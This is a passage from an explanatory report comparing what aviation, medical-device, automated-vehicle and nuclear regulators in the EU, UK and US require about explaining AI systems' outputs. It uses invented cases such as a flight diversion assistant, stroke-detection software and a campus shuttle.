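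The work also moves some topics between headings. Waller's November 2025 slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* showed over-reliance on AI moving from the ethics assessment to human factors, and users' interaction with AI moving to explainability. Applicants who have organised their evidence by Issue 02's headings will probably need to rearrange some of it.

Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, from June 2026, mainly widens the scope to include Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). EASA took comments until 12 August and describes Issue 03 as the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

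According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the draft's opening chapters, the draft separates explanations for development from those for operation. It also describes "remote oversight", in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. That person may not have been following the flight, so they would need an explanation of the situation before an explanation of the system's latest output.

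EASA's public summaries of the two drafts do not mention a way to demonstrate validity, which is the method missing for EXP-17. The summary of NPA 2025-07 describes its purpose and scope, and the announcement of Proposed Issue 03 lists the added techniques and levels. Summaries leave out a great deal, so an applicant should check the draft specifications and means of compliance directly. Until EASA adopts a method, the applicant should plan to develop its own.

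Neither draft is binding yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to each aviation domain, as Article 108 of the AI Act requires for several of them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* said this proposal was planned for 2026. For the assistant, the changes to the rules on airworthiness, air operations and aircrew training will matter most.

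An applicant can still face binding requirements before then. EASA has said it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are additional requirements for a design with novel features. Once EASA sets such a condition for the diversion assistant, the manufacturer must meet it, even though the Concept Paper is only guidance.

### How the FAA differs

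The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance has no counterpart to EASA's EXP objectives. It sets out principles and a programme of work, and leaves the FAA's performance-based requirements unchanged. Under this approach, an explanation of the model is one possible piece of evidence for safety, whereas EASA asks for explainability as a property of the system.

The difference could affect what the manufacturer has to build. It might satisfy the FAA with extensive testing and conventional software that blocks unsafe recommendations, without explaining why the model ranks B above A. Under EASA's objectives, the manufacturer would still have to address what the crew needs to judge the ranking. The FAA can ask for explanations in a particular project, but the roadmap does not specify in advance which ones applicants should prepare.

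The FAA and EASA are closer on the basic design of cockpit displays. Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes closely matches EASA's specification of the same number. It requires clear information and predictable system behaviour, so the FAA could object to a confusing display, but the rule does not require a system to give the reasons behind a ranking.

Both authorities currently settle much of this separately for each project, the FAA through issue papers and EASA through special conditions. A common industry standard could narrow the gap. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is developing ED-324 with SAE, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date. In June, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported plans for regular leadership reviews between the two agencies that will cover certification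 and flight deck automation. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both the US and Europe should design to EASA's objectives from the start, because adding faithful explanations to a finished model may be difficult.

### What the diversion crew would see

Developers are demonstrating products of this kind. Ryan reported that FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, was among ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026. The company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the software is intended to let the crew trace its reasoning. Under EXP-17, an applicant would need evidence for a claim like that.

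Pilots first learn about the invented assistant's behaviour in training. They learn that the model was trained on records of past diversions, few of which involved small airports in winter, and that its ranking does not account for runway closures announced after the last data update. In the simulator, they practise what to do when the display shows low confidence or conditions outside the assistant's limits. They also practise with a ranking that looks reasonable but is wrong, so they know what an error might look like.

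When the passenger develops chest pains, the display shows airport B first, 40 minutes away, and airport A second, 25 minutes away. Next to B, it shows that the longer runway contributed most to its ranking, the weather report is 50 minutes old, and the fuel on landing will be close to the reserve. The confidence figure is below the specified minimum, so a caution appears above the list. The display has to show all of this with the ranking because the crew will use it to decide.

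The captain selects A and asks for more detail. The display shows that A has a shorter runway, which is still long enough for the aircraft, and that medical facilities had almost no effect on the order. The captain can see that a longer runway is a poor reason to fly another 15 minutes with a patient on board. The crew checks the travel time from each airport to a cardiac unit and then decides. Ideally, the engineers or the authority would have found the problem before approval, but a faithful explanation gives the crew a chance to catch it too.

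If there were smoke in the cabin instead, the display would have to be much shorter. It might show only the nearest suitable airport, the flying time and any warning that the assistant is outside its limits. The crew could look at the reasons later, but the warning would have to stay because EXP-19 applies to unsafe operating conditions even when time is short.

Suppose the crew decides on B, and the wind there strengthens 20 minutes later. The assistant should show the new ranking and the change that caused it, so the pilots do not have to compare two lists from memory. After landing, they can call up the full explanation for their debrief. An investigator could use the recorded inputs, outputs and crew actions to reconstruct what the display showed when the captain chose.

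## What medical device regulators ask for

EASA asks for explanations from systems it already regulates, but in US medical law, a doctor's ability to check the reasons behind software's recommendations helps decide whether the software is a medical device at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, does not review software before sale if it is not a device. Developers of software that is a device must follow binding rules on testing and labelling, and there is also a good deal of non-binding advice on explanation.

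### When decision-support software is not a device

In 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this provision, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
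2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version is dated 29 January, and *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, is a transcript of it.

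Many AI products fail the condition on inputs. A radiologist's written report and a single blood glucose result count as medical information, but a scan is an image, and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Software that analyses scans or heart traces is therefore a device, regardless of how clear its explanations are.

The condition on recommendations covers software that gives a professional a list of options, ranked or not, to weigh along with everything else they know. It does not cover software that directs the professional's judgement or advises patients or their carers.

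The condition that doctors can review the basis for the software's recommendations is the closest thing in US device law to a test of explanation. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, and their required quality. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, with enough about the data and study results for doctors to judge whether they fit their own patients. All of this can go in a manual, but the output itself should show information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected input.

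One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease from practice guidelines. The software shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected data are missing from the record. A doctor who disagrees can look up the guideline and check the match.

A trained model is harder to check in this way. The FDA does not exclude such models. It lists AI among the approaches a developer might summarise, and it applies the same standard to complex and proprietary software as to any other. But it also considers it helpful for the doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. Suppose software recommends an antibiotic and gives the patient's recent hospital stay as the reason, but the model responded only to earlier antibiotic use. The doctor can confirm the hospital stay and still not have reviewed the basis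 for the recommendation.

The FDA does not specify a test for this kind of error. The statute's criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to do. A developer who knew that the displayed reasons were not the model's would struggle to claim that the software was intended to let a professional review the basis for its recommendations. Developers may use approaches other than the FDA's if those approaches let the professional review that basis. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach works.

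Software that supports critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA considers that a professional making such a decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, even if it explains the alarm well. EASA makes the same observation about busy crews, but responds by allowing the explanation to come later.

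Developers initially decide for themselves whether their software qualifies for the exemption, so doctors can start using it before anyone at the FDA has looked at the explanation. The explanations with the most legal weight in the US system may therefore get the least official scrutiny, although the FDA can still challenge a developer's decision afterwards.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced the new version on 29 January, so summaries written between those dates describe an outdated version. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note on the 6 January version, calls the updates incremental, which seems fair because the four conditions are in the statute and the FDA can change only how it interprets them.

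The most useful change for developers concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists a more relaxed approach to such outputs among the main differences from 2022. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements. The antibiotic software could benefit, but it would still legally be a device, and the FDA could withdraw the policy.

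Under this narrow policy, the FDA would not enforce the requirements against software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The other notable change concerns urgent decisions, though developers of urgent tools gain little from it. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the condition on recommendations. It now considers urgency, together with the level of automation, when assessing whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. The 29 January text does not fully separate the two conditions, since it still lists several urgent uses as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

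### The 2024 transparency principles

For software that is a device, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) have published a set of principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). It defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. It uses "logic" to mean information about how the device reached a result, or the basis for a decision, and "explainability" to mean the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.

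Explainability is thus an optional part of transparency. The regulators consider it valuable to provide a model's logic "when this information is available and easily understood". A manufacturer with an opaque model could reply that the information is not available without contradicting the principles. The principles also contain no test of whether the logic shown to a doctor is the logic the model used.

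The regulators arrange their advice under six questions:

| Question | What the regulators suggest |
|---|---|
| Who? | Inform the people who use the device, the patients it affects, and those who decide whether to buy or pay for it |
| Why? | Help people use the device safely, weigh its risks and benefits, and detect errors, bias or declining performance |
| What? | Describe the purpose, inputs, outputs, place in the workflow, performance, data and limits, and the logic when available |
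| Where? | Use the whole interface, including the screen, alarms, training, packaging and labelling |
| When? | Give details before purchase, notices when the device changes, and warnings at risky steps or when an input triggers them |
| How? | Design with users, choose a suitable level of detail, and put content in order of importance |

The advice on limits is probably the most useful part. It covers known failure modes, confidence intervals, patient groups that are poorly represented in the data, and situations where the inputs will not match the development data. A manufacturer can supply this information without examining the model's internal workings. It may well be more useful than a list of influential inputs to a doctor deciding whether to trust a result for an unusual patient.

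### The draft guidance of January 2025

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that turned this general advice into something closer to a checklist. It covers what a manufacturer should include in its application to market the device, what the reviewer should be able to see of the user interface, and what information the labelling should contain for users.

The FDA recommends that the submission describe the device's inputs and outputs, intended users, role in clinical work and degree of automation. It should also describe the model's design and training, the sources of the data, and how the test data were kept separate from the training data. It should report performance for relevant groups of patients and the uncertainty in those results. The risk assessment should consider what happens if a user misunderstands or lacks information.

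The FDA suggests documenting the user interface with pictures or a recorded demonstration, sample reports, and a description of the steps a user follows. These let the reviewer judge what the clinician will know when making a decision. A warning deep in the manual is much less convincing if the recording shows a radiologist closing the result after ten seconds.

The **labelling** should state in plain language that the device uses AI and how the AI contributes to the device's purpose. It should also describe the inputs, outputs, development data, measured performance and known limitations. The FDA offers a model card, a short standardised summary of a model, as one possible format. It does not require heat maps or any other method of explaining individual outputs.

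The guidance was still a draft when the FDA drew up its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which puts a final version on the lower-priority "B-list". That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. The listing shows only that the FDA intended to finish the guidance, so manufacturers should treat the text as a draft unless the FDA's guidance database shows a final version.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

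Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, can answer the same question in many ways, so a fixed set of correct answers is a poor test of it. On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the agency's discussion paper on the subject is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the FDA expects.

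Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the FDA's proposal. The FDA proposes to judge each function by how independently it acts and by the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. For example, advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries much more risk than suggesting a cream for poison ivy, which carries little, although both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive.

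The paper proposes testing finished devices on up to ten elements, depending on each device's use and risk. Explainability is not one of them. The closest are calibration and uncertainty, where false confidence on a contested or outdated point would count as a safety failure, and communication, which includes health literacy and automation bias. Under this scheme, the FDA would examine whether the device expresses doubt when it should and how its wording affects people, but would not directly examine whether the reasons in a generated answer were the ones that produced it.

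That may be a sensible choice for language models, whose accounts of their own reasoning tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful. But it leaves a gap, because a doctor who reads a fluent justification next to a diagnosis will probably assume the diagnosis was based on it. The FDA was more explicit about explanation in 2024. According to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, an FDA paper from that year suggests that new qualitative methods could help describe a generative model's transparency and explainability.

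The 2026 paper also discusses how to explain a model that the device maker did not build. The FDA raises the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a large general model could describe its architecture, training data and known failures in healthcare. Device makers could refer to the file with permission. This would give FDA reviewers information that the device maker may never see, but doctors would still depend on the labelling. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose.

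### How the commenters differ

Comments closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, counted more than 500 and found competing advice.

One disagreement is about who should check the output. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Showing the doctor a reason for the output can shift responsibility away from the maker, who can then argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. That argument is weak if the doctor had no realistic way to check the reason.

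Business groups worry more about unclear or excessive rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part view of risk but wants objective criteria for applying it. It prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", and asks the FDA to decide first whether section 520(o) exempts a function.

The Chamber also objects to treating tools for patients as riskier simply because patients use them. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is concerned that people with limited medical knowledge may not recognise an error. The Chamber's objection is reasonable for information that a patient will later discuss with a professional, who can correct it. The FDA's concern is stronger for advice that a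 patient acts on alone, and an explanation does little to address it if the patient cannot judge the explanation either.

Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from design requirements, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The same problem applies to explanations, because a manufacturer cannot show that an explanation is good enough without first stating what it has to achieve, such as helping most radiologists notice when the software has misread a scan.

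None of this is likely to produce firm rules soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but key guidance only years later. Formal policy on generative AI could take months or years, and individual approvals may set the precedents in the meantime.

### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

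In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is "suggested or recommended, but not required". Binding duties come from the statute and the device regulations.

| Source | Force | What it means for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Section 520(o)(1)(E) | Law | Exempts some software, partly on the ground that a professional can review its basis |
| Decision-support guidance, January 2026 | Final guidance, not binding | Recommends what to show that professional |
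| Device regulations | Law | Require adequate labelling and controlled design, and for some device types a description of the algorithm |
| Transparency principles, 2024 | Good practice | Suggest giving the logic when available |
| AI device guidance, January 2025 | Published as a draft, not binding | Recommends contents for the submission, interface and labelling |
| Generative AI paper, August 2026 | Discussion only | Asks questions and sets no expectations |

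The regulation 21 CFR 892.2080 applies to software that flags urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, major components, limitations and effect on patient care. The labelling must cover situations in which the device may fail or perform below its expected level. The regulation requires transparency and global explanation, but not a reason for each flagged scan.

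Recommendations also have some practical force. An FDA reviewer who cannot tell from the submission whether a device is safe and effective can ask for more information, and the draft guidance gives a fair idea of what the reviewer will ask. A manufacturer that departs from the guidance should be ready to answer those questions in its own way.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, verify and validate it, and reduce the risk of errors in use. The instructions must include what users need to know about performance, residual risks and limits. The regulation has no article on explainability, but the notified body can use these general duties to ask how a model works. The AI Act will add explicit duties on interpretation from August 2028.

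The EU has no counterpart to the American exemption. Software with a medical purpose is a device there even if a doctor can review the reasons for its output. The antibiotic software, which the FDA might not regulate, would therefore be a regulated device in the EU and would generally have to be assessed by a notified body. Its explanations would be part of the evidence for approval.

Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and contain no explicit duty to explain AI. The MHRA has relied on guidance instead. Its 2022 programme for software and AI included a strand on interpretability called Project Glass Box, and it published the joint principles as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise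 on a new framework, which it planned to publish in 2026. A manufacturer preparing a UK application should check whether that framework has changed or replaced the 2024 principles.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) also has two clinical safety standards of its own, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. The hazard log lists what could harm a patient, how likely and serious each harm is, and what will prevent it. Neither standard specifies what evidence an AI model's explanations should contribute.

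The Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework, proposed in 2025, would add explanations to these files. Explanations of the model as a whole would help identify hazards, and explanations of single cases would help verify the software's behaviour. Further checks would cover whether clinicians can use the explanations, whether staff can trace decisions, and whether the model's reasoning changes after deployment.

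Suppose a global explanation shows that stroke software relies partly on which scanner produced the image, because the hospital that supplied the training data sent its sickest patients to one machine. The manufacturer would log the hazard that the software may miss strokes on scans from other machines. It could retrain the model to remove the dependence, and a hospital using the software could check the miss rate for each of its scanners.

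The proposal is attractive because hospitals already have people who maintain these files and can refuse a system whose hazards are not under control. Its weakness is that it accepts the output of common explanation methods as safety evidence. If the method had not revealed the dependence on the scanner, the log would still have looked complete. The file would therefore also need evidence that the explanations are faithful. The framework is based on a mapping of existing standards and has not been tested in hospitals to see whether it prevents harm.

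### What one diagnostic device would have to tell each audience

The stroke software from the AI Act example gives each brain scan a score and marks the suspicious region. Because it analyses an image, it is a device in the US, and explaining its output cannot exempt it. If the manufacturer markets it for moving urgent scans up the reading list, the regulation on flagging software would probably apply. If it is meant to help diagnose the stroke, it would more likely fall under a different classification with its own controls.

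The FDA reviewer would need a description of the model, the source of the scans and the method experts used to identify strokes in them. Suppose the software found 90 of 100 strokes in testing, but only 60 of 100 small strokes near the back of the brain. The submission should report both figures, because the first figure alone would not show the weakness. It should also include screenshots of the score, the marked region and any warnings. If the manufacturer claims that the marked region drove the score, it should supply evidence, such as how the score changes when engineers mask that region.

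The reviewer should also ask what a score of 0.8 means outside the test. Suppose 40% of the test patients had a stroke, including 80% of those who scored about 0.8. In a hospital where only 5% of scanned patients have had a stroke, the same score would mean roughly a 25% chance, even if the software performed just as well, so it would be wrong to label the score "80% probability" there.

The radiologist needs the score, an explanation of what it means for that hospital's patients, the marked region, and a warning if the patient moved during the scan. The labelling should explain that the software often misses small strokes near the back of the brain and that unmarked scans still need a full reading. This weakness should also appear on the screen, since it matters most when the software has marked nothing for the radiologist to question. Details of the training procedure can stay in the manual.

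**The patient** has no right under US device law to an explanation of the result, but the transparency principles include patients among the relevant audiences. A short account would cover most of what they need. The hospital could tell them that software checked the scan for signs of stroke, that it misses some strokes, and that a radiologist read the scan and made the diagnosis. If the radiologist disagreed with the software, the patient may also want to know why, which only the radiologist can explain.

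## What vehicle, nuclear and rail regulators ask for

Vehicle, nuclear and rail regulators have no list of explanation objectives like EASA's. Most judge a system by its safety case or a similar file of argument and evidence, and an explanation of the AI counts only as far as it strengthens that argument. Applicants are therefore fairly free to choose what to explain, but reviewers have no checklist for deciding whether the explanations are good enough.

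### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved two texts regulating fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations in this area. The two texts set largely the same technical requirements but differ in legal effect.

The Global Technical Regulation is complete, but it doesn't bind manufacturers in a country until that country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, countries in the underlying agreement are expected to start that process, but can give notice if they find they cannot adopt the text.

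The second text, UN Regulation No. 185, would let one country's approval count in others, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. If adopted, it would take effect the same day, around the end of January 2027. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a supplier's summary, describes both texts as formally adopted, which is premature for Regulation No. 185.

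The new rules require manufacturers to have audited safety management, credible testing and structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also stresses that there is no single performance metric.

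A manufacturer could pass a fixed test without explaining anything, but a safety case has to argue that good results on tested roads will carry over to untested ones. That argument is easier to make if the manufacturer can show what the system responds to. However, NHTSA's list of the draft's contents does not include explanations of individual driving decisions.

A guidance document on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide may add more detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that still needed restructuring before the working party's September session.

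### What the EU already requires manufacturers to explain

The EU has had binding rules for some driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) originally covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The Commission amended it in March 2026 (European Commission, 2026), so applicants should work from the consolidated text. The details below come from the 2022 version.

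The manufacturer must explain the system's functions and its safety concept, meaning the measures that keep it free of unreasonable risk. The file must list every input and sensed variable, give its working range and describe how it affects the vehicle's behaviour. It must also outline the software's architecture and show how the developers arrived at its logic. A separate hazard analysis must cover the decision-making behind manoeuvres such as emergency braking. The manufacturer may keep this analysis on its own premises but must open it to inspection.

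The duty to describe each variable is close to a demand for a global explanation, but it suits conventional software better than neural networks. A company seeking approval for a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus, for example, can describe the effect of wheel speed in a sentence, but nobody can describe the effect of each of the millions of pixel values in a camera image. The company would have to describe the objects that the software detects in the image and how they affect the shuttle's behaviour. The company would be sensible to agree this approach with the authority early, because the regulation does not specify how finely to divide the inputs.

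The authority then makes spot checks to establish that the argument for the safety concept is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has implemented it in the system's functions. An argument can be understandable and logical but false. Suppose the manufacturer writes in the file that the shuttle slows in fog because it measures visibility, but the model learned to slow when the vehicles ahead have their fog lamps on. A test in foggy traffic would not reveal the error, because the shuttle would slow as expected, but on an empty foggy road it would fail to slow.

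The regulation gives the authority the means to find this out. The authority must use targeted checks and tests to verify that the vehicle matches the documented design, and it can choose which functions to test on a track. It could therefore ask for a foggy run with no other traffic. But the regulation does not require it to choose tests that would distinguish a true explanation from a merely plausible one, so that choice is left largely to the assessor.

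### What passengers, drivers and remote operators learn

People in or around the vehicle receive much less information, mostly about what the vehicle is doing rather than why. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, occupants must get adequate information wherever safe operation requires it. The vehicle must signal major failures immediately and show when it is about to stop in a safe place. If the safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must have a way to call that person.

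The operating manual must describe how the system functions and what each group should do if the system fails. It must include instructions for occupants, but occupants are not on the list of people who must receive it. The shuttle company would therefore have to put the important parts on a screen or sign inside the vehicle.

Remote operators have the strongest need for a local explanation. They do not drive, but they may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. The regulation requires cameras that let them assess the situation inside and outside the vehicle. It does not require the vehicle to show them why it stopped or why it proposes to pull out, although it must record the reason for certain events "as appropriate". If the shuttle stops because its software has misclassified a plastic bag as a child, an operator who sees only the camera picture may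 not realise the mistake. A display that outlines the bag and labels it "pedestrian" would help far more than a general warning.

Some vehicles will also have a person on board who must take over on request. AUTOCRYPT reports that under the UN rules, the system must check that this person is ready before handing back control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds. A driver with a few seconds to react needs a clear request and perhaps one word about the hazard. A fuller explanation can come later, which EASA also accepts for pilots in an emergency.

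### Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national authorisation to technical approval. A vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" of whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government will use a statement of safety principles to apply the test, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles for consultation in June.

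The department considered a principle on explainability but left it out of the draft, concluding, as it did for resistance to cyberattacks, that it was "best dealt with elsewhere". It refers readers to another document for its approach to cyber security, but gives no such reference for explainability. The nearest draft principle is that vehicles should behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand, and signal their intentions clearly. A cyclist needs to know that the shuttle is about to turn, and predictable behaviour may well be more useful for that than an explanation.

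The Department for Transport also published the responses to an earlier call for evidence. Of the 61 people and organisations who answered the question on excluded principles, 61% agreed with the department's approach and 26% disagreed. The question covered three excluded principles at once, so this is weak evidence of support for leaving out explainability in particular. Those who wanted explainability included argued mainly that people won't trust a vehicle unless they understand why it behaved as it did. Some also thought that leaving it out could weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions.

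Including explainability in the principles used to authorise vehicles would give the authority grounds to ask why a vehicle passed its tests. This is a stronger reason to include it than public trust, which is a real concern but one that an authorisation principle is poorly suited to address. Some respondents worried that the scheme relies too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, and this is more worrying if nobody has a duty to check the reasoning in them.

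The Act provides some protection by making it an offence for the company responsible for an authorised vehicle to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information when asked. A company that knowingly gave an untrue explanation of the fog behaviour would be taking a serious legal risk. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead drivers about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

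Most of the practical detail is still to come. The June consultation leaves the authorisation process and the handover of control to other rules, and Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. Those rules could still require explanations from manufacturers.

### The US federal position

US car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so there is usually no approval file that could include an explanation of the software. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research on how 81 of those standards apply to vehicles with automated driving. The standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and do not require a manufacturer to explain how the software makes decisions.

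The US endorsed the UN's Global Technical Regulation, according to Xinhua, but would need its own rulemaking to make a safety case a federal requirement. For now, federal oversight focuses on vehicles after they are sold. NHTSA (2026) has asked the White House budget office to reinstate for three years its collection of crash and incident reports on automated driving and some driver assistance systems, with reduced reporting duties. NHTSA can use such reports to find a pattern of failures, then investigate and demand information from the manufacturer, so a manufacturer may not have to explain its system to the federal government until something has gone wrong.

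### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Two established standards cover the safety of vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Neither offers much guidance on models whose behaviour comes from their training data.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends both to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the model, the selection and checking of data, testing, safety analysis, and monitoring in service. It also calls for an assurance argument that connects this work to the vehicle's safety. For the shuttle, a requirement to stop for pedestrians would lead to requirements for the detector, then to data that include people in wheelchairs and hospital gowns, and then to tests of the detector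 on those groups.

An explanation is one piece of evidence among several here. If saliency maps suggest that the detector responds to the pavement rather than the person, the safety analysis should treat that as a possible cause of missed pedestrians and investigate it. The specification is voluntary, and following it does not prove that the maps are faithful. It mainly helps reviewers see where an explanation is meant to support the safety argument and ask whether the argument would hold without it.

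### How nuclear regulators scale the evidence

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out shared principles and creates no new requirements. The paper grades AI systems by the consequence of a failure and by the degree of autonomy, and expects more evidence as either increases. Some invented examples show how this could affect explanations:

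| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor consequence** | Software sorts maintenance reports for an engineer. Ordinary testing and a plain description are enough. | Software adjusts the heating in an office building. The owner needs monitoring and an easy way to switch it off. |
| **Serious consequence** | Software marks possible cracks on scans of a pressure vessel. The inspector needs to see where and why, and the reviewer needs the rate of missed cracks. | Software controls reactor power by itself. The reviewer needs the strongest evidence, and separate conventional protection must keep the plant safe if the software fails. |

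The crack-detection software is the hardest case for explanation. Its autonomy is low only if the inspector who makes the decision can detect its mistakes, though its maker will want to argue that having an inspector decide is enough. If the inspector tends to accept whatever the software marks, the system is more autonomous in practice than its maker claims, and the regulator should ask for more evidence. An applicant that relies on a human check should therefore show that the explanation enables the person checking to detect the system's mistakes.

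The joint paper also recognises that existing nuclear standards do not fully account for AI, and it gives much attention to the design of the system around the model. This is sensible because there is no generally accepted way to calculate how often a neural network will fail, whereas engineers can analyse a simple circuit that shuts down the reactor at a set temperature. An explanation of the network can reduce doubt about it but should not replace the circuit.

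The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and expects the operator to justify how it meets them. Site licence conditions require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for operations that may affect safety. Under its assessment principles, ONR looks for good development practice in computer-based safety systems and, separately, for independent checks on the finished product. A developer's explanation of an AI system's behaviour belongs with the development evidence. If a separate team reproduces the explanation with a different method, the result could count towards the independent checks.

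ONR and the Environment Agency tried out AI proposals in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and industry discuss a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. The examples included using AI to help assess the condition of structures and to guide robots inside gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures for handling radioactive material. In a later statement of its approach to AI, published in 2024, ONR maintains that its existing goal-based regulation can accommodate the technology. The statement does not list accepted explanation methods.

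In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described four levels of AI use in its 2023 strategic plan for AI, from software that gives people insight to software that decides without human intervention. In 2024, the Southwest Research Institute carried out a review for the NRC that looked for places where existing guidance does not fit AI, including guides that assume a person will carry out an action. The NRC's quality assurance rules have long required someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design. For a trained model, that verifier would need access to the data and training records, and would probably want explanations as well.

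NRC staff also review control rooms for human factors. Their guidance calls for validation with operators in a simulator, which would test whether crews can use an AI display but not whether the reasons it gives faithfully reflect how the system reached its output. Applicants should check the current wording of any NRC rule, because a May 2025 executive order gave the agency 18 months to revise its regulations wholesale.

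### Rail has general safety rules and little on explanation

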